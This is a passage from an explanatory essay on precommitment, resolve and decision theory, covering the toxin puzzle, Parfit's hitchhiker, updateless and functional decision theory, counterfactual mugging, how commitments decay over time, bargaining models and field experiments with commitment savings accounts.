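- **Weak Link:** I should not form an intention if I believe that, when the time comes, I should reconsider and revise it.
- **Strong Link:** I should not form an intention if I believe that, were I to reconsider it when the time comes, I should revise it.

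The woman knows at midnight that if she reconsidered in the afternoon, she would find no reason to drink. She should not form the intention to drink under Strong Link, but she may under Weak Link, unless she also ought to reconsider. The two principles lead to the same conclusion only if people ought to reconsider whenever doing so would reasonably change their minds.

Holton gives a naval counterexample to Strong Link. A captain learns that an enemy is attacking from somewhere within a 30-degree arc. He could work out the exact position and fire a single missile, but he expects more attacks and needs the time for those. So he decides to fire a barrage across the whole arc when the best moment comes. If he recalculated at that moment, he would fire one well-aimed missile instead. He is still right to form the plan and not to recalculate, because the barrage saves time, though it uses more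 missiles.

Holton concludes that someone who reconsiders a resolution, judges that she should drop it and then keeps it anyway is irrational, but someone who never reconsiders need not be. His defence of the toxin drinker therefore requires only that she doesn't reflect, whereas Gauthier thinks she could reflect in the afternoon and correctly conclude that she should drink.

The captain, however, does not know what a calculation would show and would need time to find out, whereas the woman already knows what she would conclude and would need only seconds. Holton answers her case by asking how we would bring up children in a world full of such offers. He notes that we already teach them not to reopen a question after making a promise, or after knowingly leading someone to rely on them. The second lesson applies to the hitchhiker. But this answer justifies a general habit by its benefits,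 so Parfit can object to it as he did to Gauthier's dispositions.

Verbeek argues against reconsidering a resolution because last-minute judgements are often poor. Ulysses has reason to distrust his judgement of the bar once his friends are shouting to him from it, so he should decide in the office and not reconsider unless he learns something new. Verbeek contrasts him with Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls disgusting but has noticed that older boys do not. Mark should not resolve to avoid girls for life, because he has no reason to think his judgement will be worse at sixteen. The hitchhiker is like Mark in this respect, because he will be right when he thinks in town that paying will only make him poorer.

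Verbeek also responds to the objection that people cannot create reasons simply by making decisions. In his example, a mother has one treat and two equally deserving children, so she decides to toss a coin and give the treat to Peter on heads and Jane on tails. The coin lands tails. Giving the treat to Peter would now be unfair, but only because of her decision, since the opposite rule would have been just as good. The example suggests that a decision can create a reason. But the mother had no preference between the children beforehand, and a reason that can break a tie may not outweigh $1,000.

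### Resolutions that no longer hold

All these defences assume that a past decision can still have some hold on the person who made it. *Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow* (Ferrero, 2006) quotes Jean-Paul Sartre's description of a gambler who has sincerely resolved to quit. At his next chance to play, he finds that his resolution is only a memory and that "nothing prevents me from gambling". Ferrero stresses that the man is not weak-willed. McClennen concedes that a later act of will seems able to undo an earlier resolve. The philosopher Richard Moran concludes more generally that anyone who can bind himself must recognise that "I can also always unbind myself".

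Ferrero's own solution is that decisions usually work because the reasons behind them last. The gambler had good reasons to quit, and if they still apply, he can rely on his memory of having thought the matter through. This seems a fair account of most everyday decisions, but it doesn't work for the hitchhiker, whose reason for deciding to pay is gone once he has had his ride.

Pruss (2015), in *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment*, makes a similar point about policies. John blackmails Patrick, and paying would end the matter for good. Suppose John wants $1,000 and exposure would cost Patrick $5,000. Patrick is better off paying, and John, who predicts him well, knows it. Had Patrick been someone who refuses, John would have left him alone. So Patrick adopts a policy of refusing. But if John blackmails him anyway, Patrick gains $4,000 by dropping the policy. If John can foresee that,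 the policy does not protect Patrick.

### Commitments that change what the agent wants

Pruss's remedy is to treat a commitment as a change in the agent's utilities. He imagines agents who can lower the value they place on any outcome but can never raise it. To commit to refusing blackmail, Patrick lowers the value he places on every outcome in which he pays. Keeping a commitment adds no value, because if it did, people would have a reason to commit to things they were going to do anyway, such as eating breakfast.

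Suppose Patrick makes paying worse by $4,500. Paying now comes to −$5,500 and refusing is still −$5,000, so he refuses. He cannot cancel the penalty, because that would mean raising a value. He could get himself to pay by making refusal even worse, say −$6,000, but then he would end up at −$5,500, which is worse than refusing at −$5,000. John can work this out, so he never sends the demand.

This does turn a weak commitment into a strong one. Under the bond rule, Patrick gains g = $4,000 by breaking his policy and loses a bond of b = $4,500, so he would keep the policy even if he chose afresh. But Pruss has not shown that resolve alone can hold an agent, because the penalty is what keeps Patrick to his policy. An agent like McClennen's keeps his plan with no penalty. Verbeek likewise insists that Ulysses's decision to go home does not change how attractive the bar is.

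It also matters where the penalty comes from and why the agent cannot remove it. In one of Pruss's examples, it comes from an ordinary device, a robot that zaps Patrick if he pays. A reader of his post suggested guilt and the disapproval of others as penalties. Pruss replied that he meant something that needs no feelings, because failing to keep a commitment is itself a way of being worse off. If he is right, there is a penalty for breaking any promise, though it may be small. The one-way restriction is easiest to accept for promises to other people, because someone who makes a private resolution can release himself from it. Kavka allows that a promise to oneself could win the million, but only for "strange people" who take pride in never letting themselves off.

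People may have a less strange way to put something at stake privately. *Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping* (2009) argues that people can win Kavka's prize only if they have an inner power to create extra reasons for themselves, and it borrows the idea of "private side bets" from the psychiatrist George Ainslie. Ainslie describes someone who sees her present choice as a test case for what she will do on similar occasions later. If she gives in now, she loses this reward and also her grounds for expecting the later ones.

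A calculation shows how this can tip the balance. Suppose that a person values a reward due in D days at its full worth divided by 1 + D, and each week can have either 5 at once or 9 a day later. Taken alone, the immediate reward wins by 5 to 4.5. If she believes that today's choice will settle the next two weeks' choices as well, she compares

- 5 + 5/8 + 5/15 ≈ 5.96 for giving in each time,
- 9/2 + 9/9 + 9/16 ≈ 6.06 for waiting each time,

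and she waits. The commitment is now strong by the bond rule, although nobody else is involved. It is also fragile, because it depends on her seeing the choices as a series. If she can persuade herself that today is an exception, the comparison goes back to 5 against 4.5. A billionaire offering money for an intention is about as exceptional as an occasion can be.

### What resolve needs in order to be reliable

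For a resolution to work without a penalty, the agent has to avoid reconsidering what to do, and temptation makes this difficult. Holton argues in *Rational Resolve* (2004) that temptation can change people's beliefs about what is best as well as their desires. A resolute person therefore has to avoid reconsidering both what to do and what would be best. As long as she does, her beliefs about what is best stay the same, though they would change if she reconsidered, so she never acts against her own judgement.

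On Holton's account, a resolution combines an intention to do something with a second intention not to let the first be deflected. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that the second intention is just as open to temptation as the first. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) adds that independent reasons for the second intention would not be enough, because temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid.

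So something other than the intentions themselves has to maintain them. Holton believes in a distinct faculty of willpower, and in *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will*, Cohen and Handfield (2010) treat resolve as a rational capacity for maintaining one's intentions. If they are right, resolve will be as reliable as each person's capacity for it. By contrast, a $1,500 watch is enough to make anyone pay $1,000 if they value it that highly and can compare the two amounts.

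The agent also has to expect her resolve to hold, since nobody can decide to do what she is sure she will not do. Hieronymi (2026) observes in *Prediction and Decision* that such confidence can be a crucial part of someone's reason for deciding, as when a person becomes a whistle-blower partly because she is certain she will see it through. A gambler who has broken ten resolutions lacks this confidence, so he may be unable even to form an eleventh.

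A resolution also needs limits. Verbeek accepts that new information can justify dropping a plan, but that someone under time pressure may do better to stick to it even then. Gauthier's test sets a different limit, under which the hitchhiker can keep his money only if paying would leave him worse off than if he had never made the promise. He would do well to settle on a limit while he is still in the desert, because in town he will be $1,000 better off if he can find an excuse.

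## The view that a good policy needs no separate act of commitment

Suppose the hitchhiker is unconscious when the driver finds him. She has worked with him for years and knows what he would do in town, so she doesn't need to ask. He wakes up next to the ATM, and she asks for her $1,000. A resolute agent keeps to an earlier decision, but this man hasn't made a decision or a promise.

On a third view, he should still pay. Drivers who know their passengers rescue the ones who would pay in this position, so if he could have decided in advance what to do on waking up in town, he would have decided to pay. He should therefore pay now, whether or not he ever made that decision.

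The view starts from a claim its opponents accept, that an agent who expects to meet such a driver should bind himself beforehand if he can. Meacham uses this claim to criticize standard decision theory. He calls a decision rule self-recommending if an agent who used it to compare whole ways of acting would choose the one the rule itself prescribes. Causal decision theory fails this test because, by its own standards, Eve would do better to follow a rule on which she took only the first hundred slices. Evidential decision theory fails it when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, because its followers take both boxes whatever they see and so nearly always find the large prize missing. If the advance choice is the better one, a theory could build it into every decision.

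### Choosing a policy by one's starting beliefs

The best-known theory of this kind is updateless decision theory, which Dai (2009) set out in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The agent compares policies, where a policy is a rule that says what to do in each situation the agent might face. The value of a policy π is

V(π) = Σ P(w if π) × U(w)

where w ranges over the ways the world could turn out and U is the value the agent puts on each. P(w if π) is the probability of w, supposing that the agent follows π, according to the beliefs it held before observing anything. The agent finds the policy with the highest value and does whatever that policy prescribes for what it has observed. As McAllister points out in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the comparison uses no observations, so an agent that remembers the winning policy never has to calculate again.

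Despite the name, an updateless agent's best policy usually makes full use of evidence. In one of Dai's examples, a program has to state the probability that the next ball drawn from an urn will be red. The urn starts with five red balls and five white ones. The policy with the best expected score gives the share of red balls among those left, which is 4/9 after one red ball has been drawn. An agent that updated its beliefs in the ordinary way would give the same answer.

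Dai's first version of updateless decision theory compared acts one at a time, which can leave an agent with less money than it could have had. *Updateless Decision Theory* (2025), an entry in the LessWrong wiki, describes an agent that sees the result of a coin toss and may ask for $10 or $20. It gets the money only if it would have asked for the same amount after the other result. An agent that compares single acts will ask for $10 if it expects that it would have done so after the other result. Dai revised the theory to compare whole policies, so that the agent asks for $20 whichever way the coin lands.

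### Counterfactual mugging

The standard test case comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an imaginary being who predicts people reliably and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega gives a woman $10,000, but only if she would have paid $100 when asked on tails. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks her for the $100. Her answer affects nothing else in her life.

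By the beliefs she had before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. So an updateless agent pays. Omega doesn't have to be very accurate for this to hold. Being someone who pays costs her $50 on average, and each percentage point it adds to her chance of getting the prize after heads is worth another $50. Paying is the better policy if it adds more than one point.

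This is harder to accept than paying the driver. The hitchhiker's policy saved his life, while the woman hands over $100 for a prize she could have won only if the coin had landed the other way. Under Gauthier's test, she would not have to pay even if she had resolved beforehand to do so, because after tails the resolution has left her worse off than if she had never made it. An updateless store might also start its price war after the threat had failed. If a policy of fighting keeps the rival away with probability q, it is worth 10q + (1 − q), compared with 4 for a policy of sharing, so fighting is better if q is above 1/3.

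According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, a causal decision theorist would bind herself to pay Omega if she got the chance before Omega examined her, because her choice would then affect what Omega finds. Once Omega has finished, she would refuse to bind herself, even if she hadn't yet seen the coin. An evidential decision theorist would typically still bind herself at that point, because she treats her choice as evidence of what Omega found, but she too would refuse after seeing tails.

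### Functional and cohesive decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory treats a decision as the output of a function that more than one party may compute, such as the agent and someone predicting her. In one of their examples, a blackmailer sends a letter demanding $1,000, but only to people he expects to pay. Fiona, who follows the theory, has received the letter. She reasons that if her way of deciding led to paying, she would lose $1,000, and if it led to refusing, the letter would never have come. So she refuses, and a blackmailer who foresees this leaves her alone. Yudkowsky and Soares add that she would not want to switch theories even briefly after getting the letter, since an agent that did so would attract more blackmail.

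The nearest relative in academic philosophy is Meacham's cohesive decision theory, which he called "committal" in an earlier draft. A comprehensive strategy, in his terms, assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. He scores each strategy S as

CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w)

where ic stands for the agent's initial beliefs and iu for its initial values. The agent should perform the act that the best strategy assigns to its present problem. Meacham stresses that this takes no willpower, plans or foresight, and no earlier commitment, which sets it apart from the proposals of Gauthier and McClennen.

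### Formal and effective precommitment

On Chris_Leong's account, even if the man by the ATM never formally committed himself, the driver could rely on his effective precommitment, which requires no act. If the universe is deterministic, every agent is already precommitted to whatever it will in fact do, and someone who knew enough about the agent and its surroundings could predict it. Formal precommitments are visible acts, such as handing over a deposit, making a public announcement or, for a computer program, rewriting its own source code, and they differ only in being easier to predict.

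These terms do not correspond to strong and weak. A public vow with no penalty for breaking it is formal but weak. If the man by the ATM is the sort who pays, he is effectively precommitted to paying, but his commitment is also weak because nothing binds him to it.

It can be hard to say what an agent's effective precommitment is in a situation that cannot arise. For example, a man who would refuse to pay once in town can never get there with a driver who never errs, so it is unclear what he is precommitted to doing there. Chris_Leong suggests that an agent can precommit to a response to an input that describes the situation, even if the situation itself could not arise.

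### Retro-blackmail

Someone who thinks only binding counts might reply that a causal decision theorist can get all these benefits by binding herself early enough. But that is sometimes impossible, as when Meacham's predictor makes her prediction before the agent is born. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) show in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that a causal decision theorist may even turn down a chance to bind herself.

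A wealthy AI system trades on the stock market. A researcher has a computer virus that would cost the system and himself $150 million each, and only a payment of $100 million from the system would stop it. He releases the virus only if he is confident that the system will pay. Once the virus is out, a system that follows causal decision theory pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. If the system had bound itself to refuse before the researcher learned anything about the system, he would not have released the virus.

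In the retro-blackmail version, the researcher already has a copy of the system's original source code. The system can still bind itself before he decides, but he uses that code to predict whether it will. The system's losses are then as follows.

| | He predicts that it will bind itself | He predicts that it won't |
|---|---|---|
| It binds itself to refuse | $0 | $150 million |
| It doesn't bind itself | $0 | $100 million |

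A causal decision theorist treats the prediction as fixed, since nothing it does now can change the old code. Binding itself then gains nothing in the first column and costs $50 million in the second, so it declines. The researcher foresees this, releases the virus and collects $100 million. If the system is certain he predicted it would not bind itself, it would even pay $49 million to stop someone from binding it. Offering the binding before he got the code would not have helped either, as long as he was going to base his prediction on the original version.

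Soares and Fallenstein point out that the system's choice and the prediction come from the same reasoning, so the two will match. Only two cells of the table can occur, one where the system binds itself and loses nothing, and one where it doesn't and loses $100 million. An agent that saw this would bind itself, or would refuse to pay even without binding itself.

The view therefore requires an agent both to choose between policies and to treat its choice as settling what every other run of the same reasoning produces. A causal decision theorist who does only the first, and still holds the prediction fixed, pays in retro-blackmail too. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that nobody had a satisfactory formal account of the second. Such an account would need a way to reason under uncertainty about logic and mathematics, which *Updateless Decision Theory* still lists as an unsolved problem. The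 hitchhiker needs only the first if he thinks about policies while still in the desert, because the one he adopts will show in his face.

### Commitment theory

A recent post on LessWrong, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, proposes keeping the advice without claiming that following it is always rational. It suggests that readers make a "great commitment" now to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Decision theory would still study which choices are rational, while commitment theory would study how people should force their future selves to be irrational. A reader who has made the great commitment pays the driver, though he may think it irrational at the time.

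The post shows how demanding this is with a case adapted from the philosopher Will MacAskill. The last person in the universe must take one of two transparent boxes. If he takes the right one, he will spend hours cleaning up glitter. The left one contains a bomb that will burn him to death. Omega, a long-dead predictor, put the bomb there only if it predicted that he would take the right box on seeing a bomb in the left, and it errs once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases. If he commits in advance to the left box, he has a one in 10²⁴ chance of burning, whereas if he commits to the right, he will almost certainly have to clean up glitter. He should therefore commit to the left unless burning is more than 10²⁴ times as bad as cleaning. Keeping that commitment when he sees the bomb means taking the left box and burning to death.

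The post describes the great commitment as a psychological change, a kind of loyalty to one's past self. That makes it a very broad resolution, so the doubts about resolve that Sartre's gambler illustrates apply to it too. Conscience would hardly be enough to bind the man here, since he would have to find breaking his word worse than burning to death.

The post describes the great commitment as good by definition. Retro-blackmail gives a reason to doubt this, because a causal decision theorist who expects predictions based on its earlier self would not make the commitment in full. The author answers that nobody has predicted any human being's earlier self precisely enough for this to matter. That seems right, but the claim then depends on people's circumstances and is no longer true by definition.

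Dai objected in a comment that it was too early to concede that people should make themselves irrational. He would rather look for an account of rationality that lets people simply do what is rational at all times. The author replied that the recasting was meant for discussion with sceptics, and that one could also say rationality has two sides. The author does not prefer this framing, and expects that anyone who tries to justify taking the left box will end up doing metaphysics.

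### Why honour beliefs one has given up?

When Omega asks for the $100, the woman knows that the coin landed tails. The value of $4,950 depends on giving heads a probability of one half, and she no longer does, so why should she act on that value?

Schwarz refereed the paper on functional decision theory for a philosophy journal and thinks the theory is wrong. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he recalls the standard answer that being irrational would be better in some situations, and his first example is blackmail. Parfit's objection to Gauthier rests on the same idea.

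Some people ask why an agent should do what seems reasonable by its initial beliefs. Meacham replies that if "reasonable" means having the highest expected utility by current beliefs, they are assuming that standard decision theory is correct. If it means what cohesive decision theory prescribes, the agent is already doing what is reasonable. He thinks the choice between the theories should depend on which gives more plausible advice across cases. This is a fair test, but it doesn't settle the choice, because different cases support different theories. Many people would refuse to be blackmailed, as cohesive decision theory recommends, but few would follow its advice to take the box with the bomb.

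Another reply is that the woman cannot be sure where she is. If Omega makes its prediction by simulating her, then someone who sees tails may be the simulated woman, in a world where the coin really landed heads. If she gives this a probability of one half and cares about what happens to the real woman, paying is worth $4,950 even to a causal decision theorist. Similarly, Soares and Fallenstein say the AI system acts as if it can't tell whether it is seeing the virus or is only part of the blackmailer's prediction. But this reasoning doesn't depend on the woman's earlier beliefs, so it doesn't support honouring them. It also fails if Omega predicts her choice without a simulation, say from a good theory of her character.

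In a symmetrical version of the mugging, Omega asks the woman for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives her $10,000 if she would have paid on the other result. Someone who pays either way always ends up with $9,900, while someone who refuses either way gets nothing, so nobody loses by acting on the earlier beliefs. A critic can still say that each payment, taken alone, brings the woman nothing, and in the original case paying does leave her $100 poorer.

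### Which starting beliefs count

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the one half comes from. The woman relies on Omega's word that the coin was fair, and she may have heard of the coin only after it had landed. If her starting beliefs give heads a probability h, paying is worth

$10,000 × h − $100 × (1 − h)

which is positive when h is above about 0.0099. Imagine two women who are both now certain of tails. One started with h at 0.5 and the other at 0.005. They agree about everything that matters to the choice, yet one should pay and the other shouldn't, because of a difference between beliefs that neither still holds.

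Meacham considers several candidates for the starting beliefs. If they are the first beliefs the agent ever had, her conduct depends on what she thought as an infant. They might instead be the beliefs an agent ought to have with no evidence, or those an ideal thinker would start with in her place. If only one set of such beliefs is right, the two women cannot differ as they did above, but someone has to specify that set.

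An agent that goes back to an early enough state of knowledge also gives up information it needs. In the discussion of the "commitment theory" post, the author observes that an agent that set aside everything it had learned would not know what kind of universe it was in. If it goes back only part of the way, it has to justify where it stops. Not knowing mathematical facts raises a further problem, because an agent can't easily plan for what it will later work out by thinking.

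Starting beliefs also matter for Schwarz's objection that a demon might reward people for being disposed to take both boxes. Suppose a second being gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the woman expects to meet this being with probability r and Omega otherwise, a disposition to pay is worth $4,950 × (1 − r) and a disposition to refuse is worth $10,000 × r. Paying is the better policy only if r is below about 0.33. A defender of updateless decision theory can accept this, since the theory was never meant to favour one disposition in every possible world, but accepting it concedes Schwarz's point.

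### Whether "precommitment" still means anything

A precommitment is supposed to be a step someone takes, and the man who woke up by the ATM took none. Calling him effectively precommitted doesn't help much, because by the same reasoning a man who keeps his money was effectively precommitted to keeping it. Nobody can ever break a precommitment in that sense, so we can no longer use the word to identify the people a driver can rely on.

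Defenders of the view can answer that they use the idea of precommitment only as a test. The agent decides what to do by asking what it would have bound itself to, just as someone dividing a cake might ask how she would cut it if she didn't know which slice she would get. The agent doesn't need to have actually bound itself. An agent that always applied the test would keep its word even with no penalty for breaking it, and unlike Schwarz's automaton, it would still be deliberating.

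Acts of commitment would still have some uses for such an agent. It might not trust itself to apply the test under pressure, and other people might not know that it applies the test. A driver who has never met the hitchhiker might still ask for his watch, even though his old colleague can do without it.

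## Whether commitments last over time

The hitchhiker's watch only has to bind him for a car ride. Other commitments have to last for years, and they can fail in that time even if nothing surprising happens. The agent's preferences may shift, or its bond may lose value. The parties may agree to drop the commitment, or the decision may pass to someone who does not feel bound by it.

### Preferences that shift

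Suppose a man values a reward due in D days at its amount divided by 1 + D, as the person making private side bets did. He can have 60 on one day or 100 the day after. Ten days before the 60 is due, it is worth 60/11 ≈ 5.5 to him and the 100 is worth 100/12 ≈ 8.3, so he plans to wait for the 100. When the day comes, the 60 is worth 60 and the 100 is worth 100/2 = 50, so he takes the 60. His preference switches half a day before the 60 is due, even though he has learned nothing new and the rewards haven't changed.

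Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when someone who is free to reconsider a plan will keep to it. The weight a person gives a future pleasure may depend on its date or on how far away it is. A man who looks forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday gives it the same weight as the day approaches, but a weight based on distance changes as time passes. Strotz proved that plans based on distance survive reconsideration only if the agent discounts at a constant rate, so that each extra day of delay multiplies the value by the same factor. With a factor of 0.9, an agent choosing between 60 on one day and 100 the next would value them at 60 and 90 on the first day, and at 20.9 and 31.4 ten days earlier, so he would prefer the 100 both times.

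Strotz offered two remedies. A person can precommit, "either irrevocably or by contriving a penalty for his future self", and these are the two forms of strong commitment. Or he can rule out the plans he will not follow and choose the best of those left, as Ulysses did when he took the detour. Strotz also thought that upbringing teaches many people to plan consistently, although their underlying impatience remains. This learned consistency comes close to resolve, and he expected it to lapse occasionally in splurges and binges.

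For someone like this, how large a penalty must be depends on when he pays it. On the day he can take the 60, the later 100 is worth only 50 to him, so to make him wait, the penalty for taking the 60 must be worth at least 10 to him that day. If he pays it at once, a penalty of 10 is enough. If he pays it nine days later, he values it at only a tenth of its amount, so it has to be 100.

Impatience is only one source of such reversals. Shefrin's (2025) review of economic work on changing preferences also covers people who plan which risks they will accept and then change their minds as events unfold. Gul and Pesendorfer explain the same choices by temptation and self-control, with preferences that stay consistent. On an account like theirs, resisting the 60 takes effort, so a man may want someone to take the 60 away even if he could have resisted it.

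### Bonds that lose value

Suppose the driver agrees to wait for her $1,000 and keeps the $1,500 watch until she is paid. If the watch loses a fifth of its value each year, it is worth $1,200 to the man after one year and $960 after two, so it secures a payment due in one year but not one due in two. A driver willing to wait two years should ask for a watch worth at least $1,563 to him today.

A reputation also becomes less useful to an agent as fewer dealings remain, so a negotiator who retires next month has little to lose by backing down.

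A concern for reputation can also suddenly stop holding an agent to its commitment. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, describe a country that publicly insists that each country's efforts against climate change should be proportional to its net emissions per head. Before the next summit, new research shows that its own emissions per head are much higher than expected. Whether or not this is a good reason to concede, the commitment fails because the country can now make a larger concession without the penalty of seeming to abandon its principle.

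### Renegotiation

Homer's Ulysses foresaw that he would try to get out of his commitment. In the lines Strotz quotes at the head of his paper, Ulysses tells his crew to tighten the ropes if he begs them to release him. The crew had a reason to obey, since their own lives depended on the ship. A bank manager has less reason to refuse a customer who asks for his own savings back early.

Renegotiation also weakens threats. The store in the earlier example gets 4 by sharing the market and 1 by fighting a price war, so its threat to fight needed a bond of 3. The rival also gets 4 by sharing, and nothing by staying away. If the store has posted a bond of 5, sharing would leave it with 4 − 5 = −1, so without a deal it would fight and get 1. But if the two can talk after the rival has opened, the rival can pay the store 2 to share. The store then gets −1 + 2 = 1, the same as in a war, and the rival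 keeps 4 − 2 = 2, which is better than staying away. The rival foresees this deal, so it opens despite the threat.

With a bond of b, the rival has to pay b − 3 for peace, and it gains by opening as long as

4 − (b − 3) > 0

which means as long as b is less than 7. So the possibility of a deal raises the bond the store needs from 3 to 7. (A store that could bargain for more than the minimum payment would need less.) And no bond is large enough if the person holding it is willing to hand it back, a risk that grows if the parties can make such deals in secret.

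Promises are less likely than threats to be called off, because keeping a promise benefits the person who can waive it. Only the driver can release the hitchhiker from his promise, and she would lose $1,000 by doing so. Once a threat has failed, carrying it out usually benefits nobody, so everyone involved has a reason to call it off.

### Successors

Strotz regarded a person over time as "an infinity of individuals" and compared them to a family of brothers. Each year the oldest brother decides how to divide the income from an estate, then dies, and the next takes over. Every brother cares about the whole family, but they disagree about how much weight each member should get. The head of the family gains nothing by deciding what his successor should do. If he wants his own division to last, he can set up an irrevocable trust. He can also give his favourites more while he is in charge, knowing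 that they will be out of favour later.

When a government or a firm changes hands, its new leader inherits only some of the reasons to keep its commitments. A deposit held under a treaty is still at stake, but the new leader doesn't inherit the old one's guilt or personal reputation. Resolve is harder to pass on than a deposit. A defender of resolute choice can say that people should keep to their own decisions, but a new president didn't make the original decision. This doesn't matter on the view that a good policy needs no act of commitment, because the new president should then do whatever it would have been best for every holder of the office to do. Commitments might last longest under that view, provided that successive presidents agree about which policy is best and whose starting beliefs to judge it from.

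### How a threat decays

Suppose that, for all these reasons together, a commitment has a 0.95 chance of surviving each year. A country has threatened to inflict a harm of 100 on its neighbour unless the neighbour accepts a demand that costs it 40. The neighbour cannot see whether the country still means it. After t years, refusing has an expected cost of

100 × 0.95ᵗ

so the neighbour gives in only while the chance of survival is above 0.4. That chance is 0.418 after seventeen years and 0.397 after eighteen, so the threat stops working during the eighteenth year. If the yearly chance were 0.99, the threat would work for about 91 years. At 0.80 it would fail in the fifth.

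The country could keep the threat useful by asking for less. After thirty years, the chance that the commitment has survived is about 0.21, so the neighbour would still give up as much as 21 to be safe.

A generous promise can be worth relying on even after much more decay. The driver spends $50 on the trip and hopes for $1,000, so she gains on average if the chance of payment is above one in twenty. At the same rate of decay, she would accept a promise to pay in 58 years if she didn't mind waiting.

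These figures assume that every commitment is equally likely to lapse. Suppose instead that half of all countries never abandon a threat and the other half abandon theirs within a few years. A neighbour that can't tell them apart will always put the chance that a threat still holds at one half or more, so it will keep giving in. Countries with weak commitments then benefit from being mistaken for countries with strong ones.

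### Bargaining while commitments wear off

When both sides of a negotiation can commit, each may hope to outlast the other. In *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) studied negotiators who can try to bind themselves at a small cost before they bargain. If these attempts never fail and neither side uses a strategy that is always worse than some alternative, there are three possible outcomes: one side takes everything, the other side takes everything, or there is a high probability of conflict.

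Ellingsen and Miettinen's later paper, *Tough negotiations* (2014), models commitments that lapse at random. Bargaining can go on indefinitely, and a negotiator whose commitment has lapsed may make a new one. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, each side's strategy is best from every point onward and depends only on the current situation, such as who is committed to what. The only such equilibrium outcome in this model is a war of attrition, in which both sides begin by committing to incompatible offers and reach agreement once one side's commitment has lapsed. Negotiators who are more patient, more committed or less averse to risk can expect a larger share. The terms are more equal when commitments lapse faster.

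A simpler case without new commitments suggests why. Two people are dividing 100, and each values a payment 10 per cent less for every year of delay. One is still committed to his demand, but the other is no longer committed to hers. She can accept his demand or wait until his commitment lapses, after which they will split the money evenly. If it will lapse in a year, waiting is worth 45 to her, so he can't get more than 55. If it will last ten years, waiting is worth about 17 and he can get nearly 83. A durable commitment is valuable because it makes waiting for it to end worth less to the other side.

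Miettinen and Vanberg extended the 2014 model to larger groups, using commitments that last at most one round. Before each round, every member can try to commit to rejecting any proposal that gives her less than some amount, but the attempt may fail. If the group needs unanimity, there is always an equilibrium with costly delay, and delay gets worse as the group grows. If the group can decide without one of its members, no equilibrium has costly delay, because anyone who demands too much risks being left out.

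Commitments that hardly ever hold can still affect a deal. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* gives the example of the Greek prime minister Alexis Tsipras. In May 2015 he told the public that there was no possibility of his government backing down on pensions and labour rules. In July he accepted terms that broke almost all of his "red lines" in return for an 86 billion euro rescue package. Most observers had doubted that he would hold out, so it is puzzling that he drew the lines at all.

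In Tatur's model, a buyer and a seller each name a price and try to commit to it, but each attempt has only a small chance of binding. Neither knows whether the other is bound. If both insist on their prices there is no sale, so each usually prefers to compromise in case the other cannot. They name slightly different prices and almost always settle in between. The price they settle on depends on how their chances of being bound compare, even when both chances are tiny. If both are risk neutral and equally good at haggling, a seller who is three times as likely to be bound gets about three quarters of the gains from trade. A union leader's red line may therefore earn her members something even if she drops it nine times out of ten.

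People do not always use the power that a durable commitment gives them. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of subjects divide 12 euros. A proposer made an offer, which a responder accepted or rejected. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could irrevocably commit to a minimum share before the offer. A selfish responder should have demanded 10 euros, since that left the proposer with the same 2 euros as no deal, but responders committed to roughly half of the money. In later rounds, these pairs realised almost all the possible gains, while pairs without the option to commit still lost a significant part of them. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the pattern.

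### What people do with commitment devices

In the best-known field experiment on saving, reported in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a Philippine bank. A month later they offered 710 of them, chosen at random, an account that blocked withdrawals until a date or a balance that the client had chosen. The account was a strong commitment with no other attraction, and 202 people (28.4 per cent) opened one. Most of them chose a date.

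After twelve months, average savings had risen by 81 percentage points more among clients assigned to the offer than in the control group, and Ashraf and colleagues conclude that the change was lasting. Women who, like the man choosing between 60 and 100, were more impatient about the present than about the future were significantly more likely to open an account. This suggests that some of them foresaw that their preferences would reverse and wanted protection against it.

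In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers an account in which to deposit money for six months. The smokers would get the money back if they then passed a urine test for nicotine and its by-product cotinine. Otherwise, it would go to charity. Eleven per cent accepted. Among all smokers offered the account, including those who declined, the pass rate was 3 percentage points higher than in the control group. If the offer had no effect on those who declined, it raised the pass rate by about 27 points among those who accepted.

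Even so, 66 per cent of those who accepted failed to quit, according to J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, a summary by a network of poverty researchers. Their deposits cost them money and gained them nothing, like the house buyer's $2,000 bond. The economist Anett John found a similar problem in another Philippine trial, where 55 per cent of the low-income savers who took up a commitment account defaulted and lost money. Many of them knew they lacked self-control but underestimated how much, so they chose contracts they could not keep.

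The effect on smoking persisted in surprise tests at twelve months, six months after the deposits had ended. People may have kept their resolve without the deposit, or staying off cigarettes may get easier after six months, in which case they no longer needed any commitment. It is also not certain that the money caused the effect, since, as J-PAL points out, some clients also had frequent contact with the people who collected the deposits. Giné and colleagues disclose that Karlan was president of a company offering commitment contracts online and that Zinman was on its research advisory board.

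Neither main trial compared a hard commitment device with a soft one. The smoking trial also gave some people cue cards to help them manage cravings. The cards had no effect, but they were only reminders, not a soft commitment device, since nobody lost anything by ignoring them. To compare the two kinds, a trial would need to ask one group to back a pledge with a deposit and another to make the same pledge in front of their families, then vary how much each group stood to lose. Otherwise, a large fine might work better than mild embarrassment only because it was a larger penalty.

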